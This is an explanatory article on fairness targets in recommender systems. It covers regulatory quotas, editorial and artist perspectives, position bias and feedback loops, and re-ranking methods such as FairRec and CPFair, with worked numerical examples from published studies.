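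The directive partly addresses this by requiring services to make European works prominent as well. A service can do so with a dedicated section, a search option or a minimum share of European works in its banners. But the directive does not set a figure for prominence. A recommender could therefore give European films 10 per cent of exposure in a catalogue where they make up 30 per cent of the titles. Whether this was legal would depend on how each country defines prominence.

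A catalogue quota is still useful because it creates demand for European productions, which services have to buy or make to meet it. A recommender cannot show a film that the service does not have. The quota also leaves viewers free to ignore the films. It is misleading only if someone treats it as evidence of fair exposure.

The German draft is closer to an exposure quota, because it applies to the feed and requires approved items to appear at regular intervals. However, it still counts recommendations instead of attention. Two lists of ten can each contain one approved item in every five but give those items different exposure. With the logarithmic weights used earlier, approved items receive 14.9 per cent of the exposure if they are in fifth and tenth place, and 29.8 per cent if they are in first and sixth.

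The directive requires the Commission to evaluate it by 19 December 2026. Alexandersson reports that discussions about revising it include requiring social media to promote public service broadcasters and other "trusted" media, and that Britain has similar ambitions. In *Transmission Critical* (2025), the British media regulator Ofcom recommended that YouTube make public service programmes prominent on fair commercial terms, and saw a strong case for legislation, but did not propose a percentage. Without one, a platform could adapt prominence to its own design and audience, but someone would still have to decide how much exposure is enough, and providers might not learn the answer until a dispute arose.

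### Editors and the purpose of a news site

Editors have long decided what goes on a front page, so a news publisher that sets targets for its recommender is extending a power it already has. Readers who dislike the targets can switch to another site more easily than they can escape a law. But the publisher's authority covers only its own site, and a platform with a billion users cannot justify its targets by claiming to be one editor among many.

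Vrijenhoek, Kaya and colleagues (2021), in *Recommenders with a Mission*, argue that the right mix of news depends on what the publisher thinks its role in a democracy is. One of their metrics, representation, compares the opinions in a reader's recommendations with a reference distribution. They derive the reference from theories of democracy:

- A participatory publisher wants citizens to know what their society thinks, so opinions should appear in proportion to their support.
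- A deliberative publisher wants citizens to weigh arguments, so opinions should receive equal space.
- A critical publisher wants to challenge the powerful, so less common opinions should receive more space.

Suppose 80 per cent of the public supports a new road and 20 per cent opposes it. The participatory publisher would give the opponents' views 20 per cent of the space, the deliberative one 50 per cent and the critical one perhaps 80 per cent. These targets apply to the opinions in articles, not the people who wrote them, but the same reasoning works for providers. For example, a publisher can defend giving local reporters a larger share by explaining what local reporting is for.

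Once editors have chosen a share for each category of news, the recommender has to deliver those shares without ignoring what each reader likes. NAILS, a 2026 method from a Danish news publisher, moves recommendations towards the chosen shares. Its name refers to label shift, in which the overall frequency of each category changes. The usual correction for label shift multiplies each category's predicted probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

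Suppose politics makes up 20 per cent of a site's recommendations and the editors want 30 per cent. It makes up 50 per cent of recommendations for the quarter of readers who like politics and 10 per cent for the rest. The correction multiplies politics by 30/20, or 1.5, and everything else by 70/80, or 0.875.

| | Before | After the correction | With a stronger correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who like politics (one in four) | 50% | 63.2% | 66.3% |
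| Other readers (three in four) | 10% | 16.0% | 17.9% |
| Whole site | 20% | 27.8% | 30.0% |

The simple correction falls short here because the editors want a different mix but the readers have not changed. Increasing the multiplier for politics closes the gap. Either way, every reader sees more politics, and those who like it still see much more than the others do. A rule that gave every reader exactly 30 per cent politics would reach the same total by showing less to the readers who want it most and three times as much to everyone else.

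The method takes the editors' choice of 30 per cent as given. It controls only the categories, not how much exposure each provider gets within them.

### What musicians and other providers ask for

Music artists depend on exposure for their living, unlike the legislators and editors who may set a target for distributing it, so Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) interviewed artists for *What Is Fair? Exploring the Artists' Perspective on the Fairness of Music Streaming Platforms*. The artists raised several matters that a target distribution cannot represent. They wanted to know how the platforms select music, were concerned about how the platforms present it, and discussed whether a service should try to influence what people listen to.

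Their comments on exposure covered new music, the advantage of already popular artists, and the effect of repertoire size. They largely agreed that women should receive more exposure, but quotas for local music were among the more divisive ideas. Such a quota helps an artist at home but can hurt her abroad if other countries adopt one too.

Dinnissen and Bauer (2023) interviewed artists in the Netherlands for *Amplifying Artists' Voices*, and these artists also wanted more transparency and more influence over how platforms treat their music. Both sets of interviews were small. They are good evidence of the kinds of unfairness artists notice, but not of how many artists hold each opinion.

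Agreement that women should receive more exposure also leaves the target unspecified. In a companion paper, *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer turned the request into a re-ranking method that moves men's music down by a fixed number of places. That number determines women's share of exposure, and the artists had not chosen it. Letting artists decide would require showing them several possible results, including how much exposure other artists would lose under each, and asking which they preferred.

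In *Recommend Me? Designing Fairness Metrics with Providers*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) held four focus groups with two kinds of provider, online content creators and people whose profiles dating apps recommend to others. The participants described how the platforms had treated them unfairly, then worked with the researchers on goals, definitions and metrics that might capture those experiences.

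Exposure can mean different things to content creators and dating app users. A creator usually gains from a larger audience, but someone on a dating app may gain nothing from being shown to people she would never want to meet, and may prefer that fewer of them see her. An equal share of impressions could therefore be reasonable for creators but useless for her.

People who work for the same organisation can also disagree about what is fair. Smith, Buhayh and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 employees of the lending site Kiva for *The Many Faces of Fairness* and found that they pursued different ideas of fairness in their work, some of which were in tension. A service that wants to respect all of these ideas needs a way to combine them.

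### Combining fairness aims by voting

*Dynamic Fairness-Aware Recommendation Through Multi-Agent Social Choice* (Aird, Farastu and colleagues, 2024) describes SCRUF-D, a system that uses voting rules to combine fairness aims. Each aim has its own "agent", a small program with three parts. The first measures how fair recent recommendations have been by that aim's standard. The second estimates how well the aim suits the current consumer, for example by whether she has often chosen items the aim favours. The third ranks the candidate items according to the aim.

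When a consumer arrives, the system first decides which agents take part. It can always pick the agent whose aim is furthest from being met, or it can hold a lottery. Suppose unfairness is 0.4 for an agent that promotes women and 0.2 for one that promotes domestic artists. The listener's compatibility is 0.5 with the first agent and 0.9 with the second. If the lottery weights each agent by unfairness times compatibility, the weights are 0.20 and 0.18, and the first agent has a 53 per cent chance of selection. If the weights used unfairness alone, its chance would be 67 per cent.

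A voting rule, such as the Borda count, then combines the selected agents' rankings with that of the ordinary recommender. With five tracks, each ranking gives 4 points to its first choice, 3 to its second and so on down to 0, and tied tracks split their points. Suppose both agents take part, track 4 is by a woman, and tracks 3 and 5 are by domestic artists.

| Track | Recommender | Agent for women | Agent for domestic artists | Total | Total if the recommender counts twice |
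|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If the votes count equally, track 3 comes first and the woman's track rises from fourth to third. If the recommender's vote counts twice, track 1 stays first and the woman's track stays fourth. In tests on real and artificial data, Aird and colleagues found that different voting rules and ways of selecting agents led to different but consistent trade-offs between fairness and accuracy.

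The main advantage over a fixed formula is that an agent votes only when its aim is not being met. If women have received their share this week, their agent can skip the vote and leave room for another. New aims are also easy to add without redesigning the others. But no person votes in this system, and someone has to decide which aims get an agent, what counts as fair for each agent and how much weight the recommender has. If the agent for women measures fairness against a 30 per cent target, that figure needs the same justification as before.

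*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) came closer to an actual vote. It describes a system for a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from donors to organisations that distribute it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each helped build a model of their own priorities, such as how to weigh poverty against travelling distance. For every donation, the models ranked the possible recipients and a Borda count combined the rankings. The participants also considered how much weight each kind of stakeholder should have. Lee and colleagues found that taking part improved the participants' view of the procedure and the distribution of the food.

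A music service could do the same with artists and listeners, but it would have to decide how to distribute the votes. If each of its 100 artists had one vote, the 70 in group B could outvote the 30 in group A whenever the two groups disagreed. Giving the two groups equal votes would prevent this, but each A artist would then have more than twice the influence of a B artist. Artists who had already left because nobody heard them would have no vote under either rule.

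## Whether past behaviour is sound evidence for a target

Targets that follow relevance or a listener's own history usually rely on records of past behaviour. Supporters treat plays, clicks and ratings as the best available evidence of what people want. Critics reply that people can only play what they come across, so the records also reflect what the service showed them. A target based on those records would then partly copy the old ranking.

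Few deny that both taste and exposure affect behaviour, but people disagree about how much exposure matters and whether a service can remove its effect from the data.

### Position bias

People notice the top of a list more than the bottom, and they can't choose a track they haven't noticed. A simple model separates the two steps:

P(play) = P(notice) × P(play if noticed)

A service's records of listening behaviour show the combined effect of a track's position and how much the listener likes it, without separating the two. Position bias is the error that arises when a system treats this combined effect as a measure of liking.

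Suppose 1,000 listeners each see a list of two tracks, with B's track first and A's second. Everyone notices the first track and half notice the second. Listeners like both tracks equally and play one in five of the tracks they notice.

| Track | Position | Listeners who notice it | Plays | Plays per listener shown the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | First | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| A | Second | 500 | 100 | 10% |

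A system that ignores position will estimate that B's track is twice as relevant as A's. If exposure should be proportional to relevance, A's target share of exposure is one-third. With attention weights of 1 for B and 0.5 for A, A's measured share is also one-third (0.5/1.5). The metric therefore shows no gap, even though listeners like the tracks equally and B's gets twice the exposure.

### How the error persists or grows

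Position bias becomes harder to detect once the system trains on its own results. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which exposure shapes behaviour, behaviour shapes the training data, and the new data shape later exposure. In the example, the system trains on the 200 and 100 plays, gives B's track the higher score and puts it first again. The next 1,000 listeners produce the same figures, so collecting more data only increases the system's confidence in the mistaken score.

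Whether the gap grows depends on how the service turns plays into exposure. The next table shows two groups that listeners like equally, so each group's share of plays always equals its share of exposure. Group A starts with 40 per cent of the exposure.

| How the service sets the next round's exposure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to plays | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
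| In proportion to the square of plays | 40% | 30.8% | 16.5% | 3.8% |
| One-fifth split equally, the rest in proportion to plays | 40% | 42% | 43.6% | 44.9% |

The first rule preserves the initial gap. The second, a rough model of a service that concentrates exposure on whatever scores highest, reduces A's share almost to zero. Under the third, the service sets aside some exposure regardless of past plays, and A's share slowly approaches 50 per cent.

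The initial gap can be a matter of luck. Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025), in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, simulated a platform where all users agree on which creators are best. Users see one creator at a time and follow anyone better than those they already follow. The platform recommends creators roughly in proportion to their followers. An outcome is fair to the third-best creator, for example, if she is at least the third most followed. Even with such simple tastes, the worst-off creator got a fair outcome in only 57 per cent of runs. When the first two recommendations covered every ordered pair of creators equally often, every creator got a fair outcome in at least 80 per cent of runs. This ordering helped less on platforms whose history was already biased.

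The feedback loop can also distort the evidence about some consumers more than others. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) simulated the loop with a minority of women among the users. Under every algorithm, women's profiles moved further from their original preferences than men's. A calibration target based on the later profiles would therefore match women's original preferences less closely than men's.

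People with unusual tastes may have little chance to reveal them. McKinnie, Canel and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness for niche users and providers*, used film ratings to simulate users, about 1.5 per cent of whom liked horror best. With one general recommender, the average match between these horror fans' tastes and their recommendations was 0.246. It rose above 0.50 when they could switch to a recommender that specialised in horror. Their tastes had not changed, but their choices under the general recommender would have understated their interest in horror.

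### Women's share of listening on Spotify

Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer (2020), in *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming*, compared self-chosen Spotify streams, from sources such as searches and personal libraries, with recommended streams, from playlists compiled by editors or algorithms. Over 30 days from early April 2020, women and mixed-gender groups accounted for 21.75 per cent of self-chosen streams and 23.55 per cent of recommended ones. These figures count only the main performer and exclude the roughly 14 per cent of streams without gender data.

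Recommendations therefore did not reduce women's share below what listeners chose for themselves. This counts against the simplest version of the critics' argument, in which listeners want more music by women and the service withholds it. But self-chosen listening also depends on exposure, because people search for artists they have already heard on the radio or in earlier recommendations. Women's share was also low in a more recent figure from another service, Deezer, where they accounted for 26 per cent of listening time in September 2025, according to the music distributor RouteNote.

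Epps-Darling and colleagues also studied 200,000 individual paying subscribers in the United States over 28 days in 2018. They tested whether the share of women in a person's recommended streams predicted the share in that person's self-chosen streams, taking account of age, gender and favourite genre. They found a moderate positive relationship, and their model explained about 37 per cent of the variation between listeners. The link with algorithmic playlists was stronger for men than for women, and for listeners aged 18 to 29 than for those over 45.

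There are at least three possible explanations for this correlation:

- Hearing more women in recommendations leads people to seek out more women.
- People who already seek out women get more of them in recommendations, because the algorithm learns from their choices.
- Something else increases both, such as a new album by a female star.

The timing does not help to choose between them. The study refers to "future" self-chosen listening, but it describes only one 28-day period for both measures. Recommended streams counted only if they lasted at least 30 seconds, so a listener who skipped most songs by women would have had a low share of women in both measures, whatever the service recommended. Epps-Darling and colleagues state that their results are not causal.

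The study did not change anyone's recommendations, so it could not have shown that increasing women's share of recommendations led to more self-chosen listening to women. Later research has sometimes overlooked this. For example, *It's Not You, It's Me* (Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer, 2024) describes the study as having found that effect.

Genre also complicates the evidence, as it does with readers' choices of male and female authors. About 95 per cent of rap and hip-hop streams were of male-only acts, while around 40 per cent of pop streams were of acts that included at least one woman.

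### Simulations of long-run exposure

Simulations let researchers retrain a system repeatedly and see how exposure changes. Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), in *Break the Loop*, did this with listening records for about 112,000 users and 33,000 solo artists from the music site Last.fm. They added plays to the data as if every user had played all ten recommended artists, retrained the system, and repeated the process 20 times.

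Before any intervention, women made up 25.44 per cent of recommended artists and 25.26 per cent of past listening, so the algorithm reproduced the existing share almost exactly. This fits the finding in *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (2020) that collaborative filtering can pass on gender bias in its data. However, the first woman in a list had 6.8 artists above her on average, while the first man had 0.6.

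Some of this gap on Last.fm may come from differences between listeners rather than from the algorithm ranking women low in each person's list. Suppose half of listeners get lists with 45 per cent women and half get lists with 5 per cent, all in random order. Women's overall share is 25 per cent, but the first woman has about ten men above her on average, because the lists with 5 per cent women usually start with a long run of men.

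When Ferraro and colleagues moved male artists down seven places, women's share of recommendations rose almost 2 percentage points above their original share of listening, and accuracy (nDCG) fell by an average of 4.9 per cent. When they moved men down 20 places, women's share rose more than 6 points above the same baseline, and accuracy fell by 15.0 per cent. The re-ranker moved fewer artists in later rounds because the retrained algorithm was already recommending more women before re-ranking.

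That result depends heavily on the assumption that users play everything they see, which guarantees that recommending more women leads to more plays of women in the data. The simulation shows how an algorithm responds to a change in listening, but it can't show whether real listeners would change what they play.

Bauer and Ferraro (2023), in *Strategies for Mitigating Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation*, made the same assumption and tested other interventions, such as alternating women and men or moving the highest-ranked woman to first place. Each intervention changed women's exposure from the start, but exposure then stayed at about the same level for 20 rounds. They concluded that none of the interventions had broken the loop.

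The 2024 simulation by Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer used more varied assumptions about listeners. It covered about 78,000 users, two algorithms and five rounds of retraining, with four kinds of simulated user:

- Some played all ten recommended artists.
- Some played each artist with a probability of one-half.
- Some worked down the list and had a 30 per cent chance of stopping after each artist.
- Some did the same but were 10 per cent more likely to play men.

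Women's exposure varied little with the kind of user but greatly with the choice of re-ranker. Moving men down seven places brought exposure closest to the 50 per cent target. FA\*IR, set to the same target, improved exposure least, and even moving a single woman to the top of each list did more. This is understandable, because FA\*IR changes a list only when a shortfall is too large for chance to explain.

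Ferraro and colleagues conclude that the recommender affects fairness over time more than users do. But three of their four kinds of user had no preference for either gender, and the fourth had only a slight one. Every user also chose only from the recommendations, whereas real listeners can search. Users with stronger preferences might have had more effect, and the researchers plan to test this.

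Without re-ranking, the gender gap in these simulations mostly persisted instead of growing, but other gaps do grow. In *Oh, Behave!*, Lesota, Geiger and Walder (2024) simulated recommendations to listeners in different countries and found that most algorithms gradually reduced the share of local artists. Listeners in less represented countries, such as Finland, were most affected in the long term. Some algorithms preserved the average shares of local and American music but did not match the mix that listeners in each country had chosen.

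### A field experiment on hidden demand

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides the best recent evidence from real users, although its experiment did not concern fairness. It studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, in which twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos urging viewers to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10 per cent of users, the platform raised these videos' scores between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., and stopped once the user had received one.

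The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, 18.5 per cent of the first group and 2.3 per cent of the second received a reminder. The campaign raised late-night use by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent, the opposite of its intended effect. Use remained higher for several weeks after the platform stopped promoting the videos.

Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content to discover that they liked it. They call this kind of feedback "self-censoring", because a system that rarely shows something gets little evidence that it should show more. The campaign produced that evidence, and the system then recommended more related videos.

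If this explanation is right, a low number of plays can mean that people haven't had the chance to show their interest. A target based on those plays would then be too low, and a brief period of extra exposure could reveal the error. But the videos featured people who were already famous, some with over 10 million followers, so demand for unknown musicians may be quite different. The researchers also inferred the mechanism from patterns in the data. And spending more time on the app at 3 a.m. doesn't show that people were better off.

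### How much of demand is taste

Supporters of behavioural targets can accept that feedback loops exist and still maintain that many differences in demand are real. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this view in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. They modelled the choices of about 2 million US Netflix users. Because Netflix varies some recommendations at random to learn what people like, they could estimate the effect of a recommendation separately from the viewer's existing tastes.

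They compared the chance that a user would watch a title Netflix had recommended to them with the chance that an average user would watch it without a recommendation. The difference had three parts:

| Reason for the difference | Share |
|---|---|
| The users who got the recommendation were already more likely to watch the title | 51.3% |
| The recommendation had a larger effect on these users than on the average user | 41.9% |
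| The recommendation would have had some effect on any user | 6.8% |

The model also predicts that replacing Netflix's system with random recommendations would reduce viewing by 16 per cent. If people had no tastes of their own, random recommendations should work about as well as personalised ones.

Critics can point to the same study's finding that recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that they will watch it. The figure in the last row of the table is small only because the other two effects are so large. Tripling the chance of being watched matters a great deal to a provider whose work the system rarely recommends.

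Zielnicki and colleagues also infer people's tastes from what they have watched, which earlier recommendations influenced. Their study can separate the effect of today's recommendation from today's taste, but it can't show how much past exposure formed that taste. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that people often discover what they value through experience, and learn less when their experiences are too similar. The study also covers demand for individual titles, so its results don't show whether people prefer one group of providers to another.

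### Correcting for position

Relevance can still be the basis for a target despite position bias. If a service knows how likely people are to notice each position, it can correct for the bias by weighting each play by 1/P(notice). The correction for uneven sampling when estimating metrics from partial labels is based on the same idea.

In the two-track example, half the listeners notice the second position, so each of A's plays counts twice. A's 100 plays become 200, the same as B's, and its target rises from one-third to one-half. Its measured share is still one-third, so it now falls 16.7 percentage points short of its target. The target changed because the estimate of relevance changed, while the rule that exposure should be proportional to relevance stayed the same.

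The correction doesn't always make the groups equal. If A's track had received only 60 plays in second place, the corrected figure would be 120 against B's 200, and A's target would be 37.5 per cent. Supporters could reasonably attribute the remaining gap to a difference in demand.

A service can find out how likely people are to notice each position by shuffling a small proportion of its lists and comparing how often people play the same track in different places. Greminger's analysis of hotel searches and Beutel and colleagues' random pairs both relied on such shuffling. Without it, the service has to guess. If it guessed that 80 per cent of listeners notice the second position, A's plays would count as only 125 and A's target would be 38.5 per cent instead of 50.

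Reweighting also can't help with a track that the service never shows, because there are no plays to reweight. If only five people notice a track that one listener in five would play, there is a 33 per cent chance that none of them plays it, while a single play would give the correct rate. Such tracks need some extra exposure before reweighting can help.

Even perfect weights would correct only for position, not for what Ekstrand and colleagues call societal bias. If listeners play fewer songs by women because they have grown up hearing mostly men, the corrected data will accurately reflect that habit.

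### An experiment to separate taste from exposure

To find out how much exposure shapes taste, a service would have to vary exposure at random and then see what people choose for themselves. Netflix has done something close to the first step. To check their model, Zielnicki and colleagues ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, showing each group more of one category, such as films or series, in place of other titles.

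A music service could randomly assign listeners to three groups, with women performing 20, 35 or 50 per cent of the tracks recommended to each group. The tracks by women and men should be similar in genre and popularity and appear equally often in each position. Each group would need its own version of the recommender, because otherwise plays in one group would affect recommendations in another. After six months, the service would compare how much of each group's self-chosen listening was to tracks by women. Epps-Darling and colleagues warn that such experiments raise ethical concerns about manipulating what people experience, so the service should ask listeners to volunteer.

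If women's share of self-chosen listening were about 22 per cent in all three groups, six months of exposure would have had little effect on taste, and past behaviour would be fairly good evidence. If the shares were 22, 26 and 30 per cent, a target based on past listening would depend substantially on what the service had recommended. Repeat plays would help show whether people had merely heard of more women or had come to like their music.

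An experiment on listeners would miss any effect on the supply of music. Schnidman (2026), in *Playing to the Algorithm*, estimates from an economic model of Spotify that if recommendations were random, fewer songs would enter the market and they would be about eight seconds longer on average. If recommendations influence which songs labels release, they may also influence which artists get to record, but that effect could take years to appear.

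The experiment also could not show what listeners would want without any influence, since every group hears some mix of women and men. If self-chosen listening varied between the groups, the service would still have to choose which group's listening to use as evidence. Its estimate of demand would then reflect the exposure that group had received, whether equal (the 50 per cent group) or close to the present imbalance (the 20 per cent group).

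## What a provider target costs consumers

Meeting a provider target usually means giving some listeners tracks that the system would not otherwise have chosen for them. Critics say this makes recommendations worse, and that consumers never agreed to accept worse recommendations for the sake of fairness to artists. Supporters reply that the loss is small, because a large catalogue holds many tracks that suit a listener almost equally well. The size of the loss depends on how much tastes vary, how strict the target is and how long the recommendation lists are. The average loss can also be small even when a few people lose a lot. People who agree on these measurements can still disagree about how much loss is acceptable.

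### The cost of one swap

Many re-ranking methods use a formula like Steck's for calibration and look for the list with the highest value of:

sum of predicted relevance − λ × distance from the target

A higher λ gives the target more weight. In the ten-track example, group A has two tracks and a target of 30 per cent. If every track counts equally, each group differs from its target by 0.1, so the absolute differences sum to 0.2.

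Suppose the tenth track, by an artist in group B, has a 0.50 chance of suiting the listener, and the best A track outside the list has a 0.46 chance. Swapping them lowers relevance by 0.04 and reduces the distance to zero. If λ is 1, the total rises by 0.16, so the service makes the swap. For another listener, the best remaining A track has only a 0.10 chance. The swap would lower relevance by 0.40 and the total by 0.20, so the service keeps the original list.

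The loss to consumers depends on whether the target applies to each list or to all lists together. Suppose there are 500 listeners of each kind, and a second swap would reduce relevance by 0.08 for each listener of the first kind. A target for each list requires one swap in every list, which reduces total relevance by 500 × 0.04 + 500 × 0.40, or 220 units. A target for all lists together also allows two swaps for each listener of the first kind and none for the second. This gives A the same exposure and reduces total relevance by only 500 × 0.12, or 60 units, but the listeners with broader tastes bear the whole loss.

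These are losses in predicted relevance. Re-ranking cannot increase predicted relevance because the original list already contained the highest-scoring tracks. If the predictions are wrong, listeners may lose more or less than this.

### FairRec and a guaranteed minimum

In *FairRec*, Patro, Biswas and colleagues (2020) proposed a method that guarantees most providers a minimum exposure and limits how unevenly the resulting loss falls on consumers. They compare the guarantee to a minimum wage. With m consumers, k recommendations each and n providers with one item apiece, the highest minimum that every provider could receive is m × k / n, rounded down. If 1,000 listeners get ten tracks each and there are 300 artists, that minimum is 33 listeners per artist.

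The method works in two stages:

1. It makes 33 copies of each track. Listeners take turns, and each takes the most relevant available track that she does not already have. This stage ends when the copies run out or when a listener already has every track with copies left.
2. Listeners fill any remaining places with whatever suits them best, with no limit on copies.

Every artist gets some exposure, and at least n − k of them, here 290 out of 300, get the full minimum of 33 listeners. If a listener ends the first stage early, she has at most ten tracks. All the other tracks have run out of copies, so their artists have already reached 33 listeners each.

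The guarantee for consumers is called envy-freeness up to one item. Suppose a listener's own list is worth 6.0 to her and somebody else's would be worth 6.5. The guarantee still holds if removing a single track from the other list would reduce its value to her to 6.0 or less. Taking turns ensures this, because the only advantage of going first is the first pick. But the guarantee compares each consumer's list with other consumers' lists, not with what she would have received without the minimum, so it would hold even if everyone had the same bad list.

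Patro and colleagues tested FairRec on data from Google Local, which recommends nearby businesses, and from Last.fm. With a standard recommender's 20-item lists, the less exposed half of providers got only 5 per cent of exposure on Google Local and 11 per cent on Last.fm. FairRec spread exposure far more evenly, and its lists were almost as relevant as the standard ones. Always recommending the least exposed items also evened out exposure, but on Last.fm the resulting lists were only about 20 per cent as relevant as customers' best lists. The providers who lost exposure under FairRec had been very popular, and their losses averaged up to 20 per cent.

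The highest minimum is close to a target of equal shares, and in the example it takes up 9,900 of the 10,000 places. A service can choose a lower minimum, which in the tests reduced the losses of both consumers and popular providers. FairRec also assumes that every place in a list gets the same attention, so an artist could receive all 33 guaranteed places at the bottom of lists.

### When varied tastes make fairness nearly free

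In *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024) studied what determines how much users lose when a system is fairer to items. In their model, each user receives one item. They measure a user's benefit as a fraction of what her favourite item would give her, and an item's benefit as a fraction of what it would get if the system recommended it to everyone. The price of fairness is the proportion by which the worst-off user's benefit falls when the system maximizes the worst-off item's benefit.

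Suppose there are two songs. Half the listeners have a 0.9 chance of liking the first and a 0.1 chance of liking the second, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Giving everyone their favourite also gives both songs equal audiences, so fairness to the songs doesn't reduce listeners' expected benefit. If everyone instead has the first group's tastes, the policy fairest to the songs still plays each half the time, but a listener's expected benefit falls from 0.9 to 0.5, a loss of 44 per cent.

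Greenwood and colleagues proved a more general version for any number of items and two groups of users with opposite tastes, showing that the price of fairness falls steadily as the groups become closer in size. They then built a trial recommender for computer science papers on the preprint site arXiv, estimating relevance from the similarity between new papers and each user's earlier ones. In samples of 200 papers and 500 users, the worst-off user lost fairly little until the guarantee for papers reached about 90 per cent of its maximum, after which the loss rose steeply. The loss was greater among users with similar interests. They therefore advise applying a provider constraint to all users together rather than to each subgroup separately.

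Applying a provider target across all users lets a service swap recommendations for the people who mind least, but those people may object. Greenwood and colleagues cite an argument by Farastu and colleagues that this puts the burden on users with flexible tastes, who then have a reason to appear pickier than they are.

### Why new users can bear more of the cost

New users may look flexible only because the system has no data on them. Suppose the service adds a third song, which every listener has a 0.3 chance of liking, and some new listeners join. The system treats their tastes as average, so it estimates that they have a 0.5 chance of liking each of the first two songs.

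The constraint requires some listeners to hear the third song. The song gives a known listener a third of the benefit of their favourite (0.3/0.9), but seems to give a new listener 60 per cent (0.3/0.5), so the system assigns it to new listeners. In reality, each new listener also has a favourite with a 0.9 chance, and gets only a third of that benefit. Without the constraint, new listeners would have heard one of the first two songs and received 56 per cent on average.

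Greenwood and colleagues proved that, in their model, the worst-off user loses at most half of the achievable benefit to lack of data when there is no provider constraint, but can lose nearly all of it under the strictest constraint. This happens even though the system is designed to protect the worst-off user, because it relies on mistaken estimates of new users' benefits.

This extra harm did not appear in the arXiv test. When the researchers hid the data on 10 per cent of users, those users got poor recommendations with or without the constraint. On average, the constraint did not worsen the effect of the missing data. The theorem is a reason to check new users' results separately, but it does not show that the constraint usually harms them more.

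### Longer lists

Most services recommend several items at a time. In *Equity by Design*, Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026) repeated the analysis with lists of one, five and ten items, using film ratings from MovieLens, Amazon reviews and simulated data. Their method, like FairRec, guarantees each provider a minimum number of recommendations. With one item per consumer, even the highest minimum barely reduced average relevance. With ten items, the highest minimum reduced average relevance by 15 to 25 per cent, depending on the dataset.

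A longer list can make equal exposure worse for consumers. Suppose four listeners each have a different favourite among four artists. One artist, P, is the second choice of the three listeners who prefer someone else. With one recommendation each, everyone gets their favourite and every artist appears once. With two recommendations each, equal exposure means every artist appears twice. P's fan gets one of P's two places, so only one of the other three listeners can have P as well. The remaining two get an artist they like less than P.

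The MovieLens result for single items is not evidence that provider fairness leaves consumers no worse off, because the constraint required nothing in that case. The dataset has 943 consumers and 1,680 providers, so with one recommendation per consumer, some providers must receive none, and the highest possible minimum across providers is zero. The other two datasets have as many consumers as providers, so there the constraint required a recommendation for every provider.

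To illustrate how a provider guarantee can leave consumers no worse off, Seputis and colleagues describe a service with 1,000 listeners and ten artists, where each artist can easily reach 100 people. This also depends on listeners having varied tastes. If all 1,000 preferred the same artist, the guarantee would deprive 900 of them of their first choice. Seputis and colleagues later attribute the result mainly to varied tastes. List length isn't decisive either, since FairRec's 20-item lists lost little relevance under a similar guarantee.

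How much consumers lose also depends on how strict the guarantee is. In a smaller Amazon sample, with the guaranteed minimum set at half its highest level, average consumer utility was 0.95 for ten items and 0.94 for 25, where 1 appears to represent each consumer's best possible list. In a simulation, moderate guarantees also often increased the share of goods sold, because spreading recommendations meant that fewer items sold out early. This benefit would not apply to songs or films, which cannot sell out.

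Seputis and colleagues also divided consumers into groups, such as people who prefer the same film genre. When the system maximised average relevance or protected the worst-off individual, recommendations for the worst-served groups were 20 to 40 per cent less relevant than those for the best-served groups. To reduce this gap, they minimised the average loss among only the worst-served groups, a measure called conditional value at risk. For example, if four groups lose 2, 4, 6 and 20 per cent, the average loss is 8 per cent across all four but 13 per cent for the worse-off half. Minimising this measure narrowed the gaps between groups with little loss to the others.

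### CPFair and the gap between consumers

Concern about uneven losses is older than these results. Leonhardt, Anand and Khosla (2018), in *User Fairness in Recommender Systems*, found that two methods for recommending a wider range of items increased disparities among users. Naghiaei, Rahmani and Deldjoo (2022), in *CPFair*, tried to deal with both sides at once by re-ranking lists to maximise:

predicted relevance − λ₁ × consumer gap − λ₂ × provider gap

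The consumer gap is the difference in recommendation quality between the most active 5 per cent of users and everyone else. The provider gap is the difference in exposure between the most popular 20 per cent of items and the rest. The researchers say a designer has to choose the ideal distribution first, and they chose equal exposure for the two groups of items.

Across eight datasets and four recommenders, average accuracy (nDCG) was 0.2832 before re-ranking. It fell to 0.2756 after re-ranking for provider fairness alone, and rose to 0.2868 after re-ranking for both provider and consumer fairness. Accuracy can rise even though predicted relevance falls, because accuracy is measured on choices held out from training and the predictions contain errors.

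With one recommender on data from the review site Epinions, quality rose from 0.0427 to 0.0439 for the less active users but fell from 0.0840 to 0.0749 for the most active. The overall average rose because the less active group made up 95 per cent of users.

*A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization* (Rahmani, Naghiaei and Deldjoo, 2024), a longer version of the study, also compares "mainstream" users, whose histories contain the most popular items, with everyone else. The results depended on the grouping. The table shows the most striking case, from one recommender on Last.fm.

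| | Before | After re-ranking for both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Quality for mainstream users | 0.0779 | 0.0106 |
| Quality for other users | 0.0499 | 0.0561 |
| Quality for all users | 0.0555 | 0.0470 |
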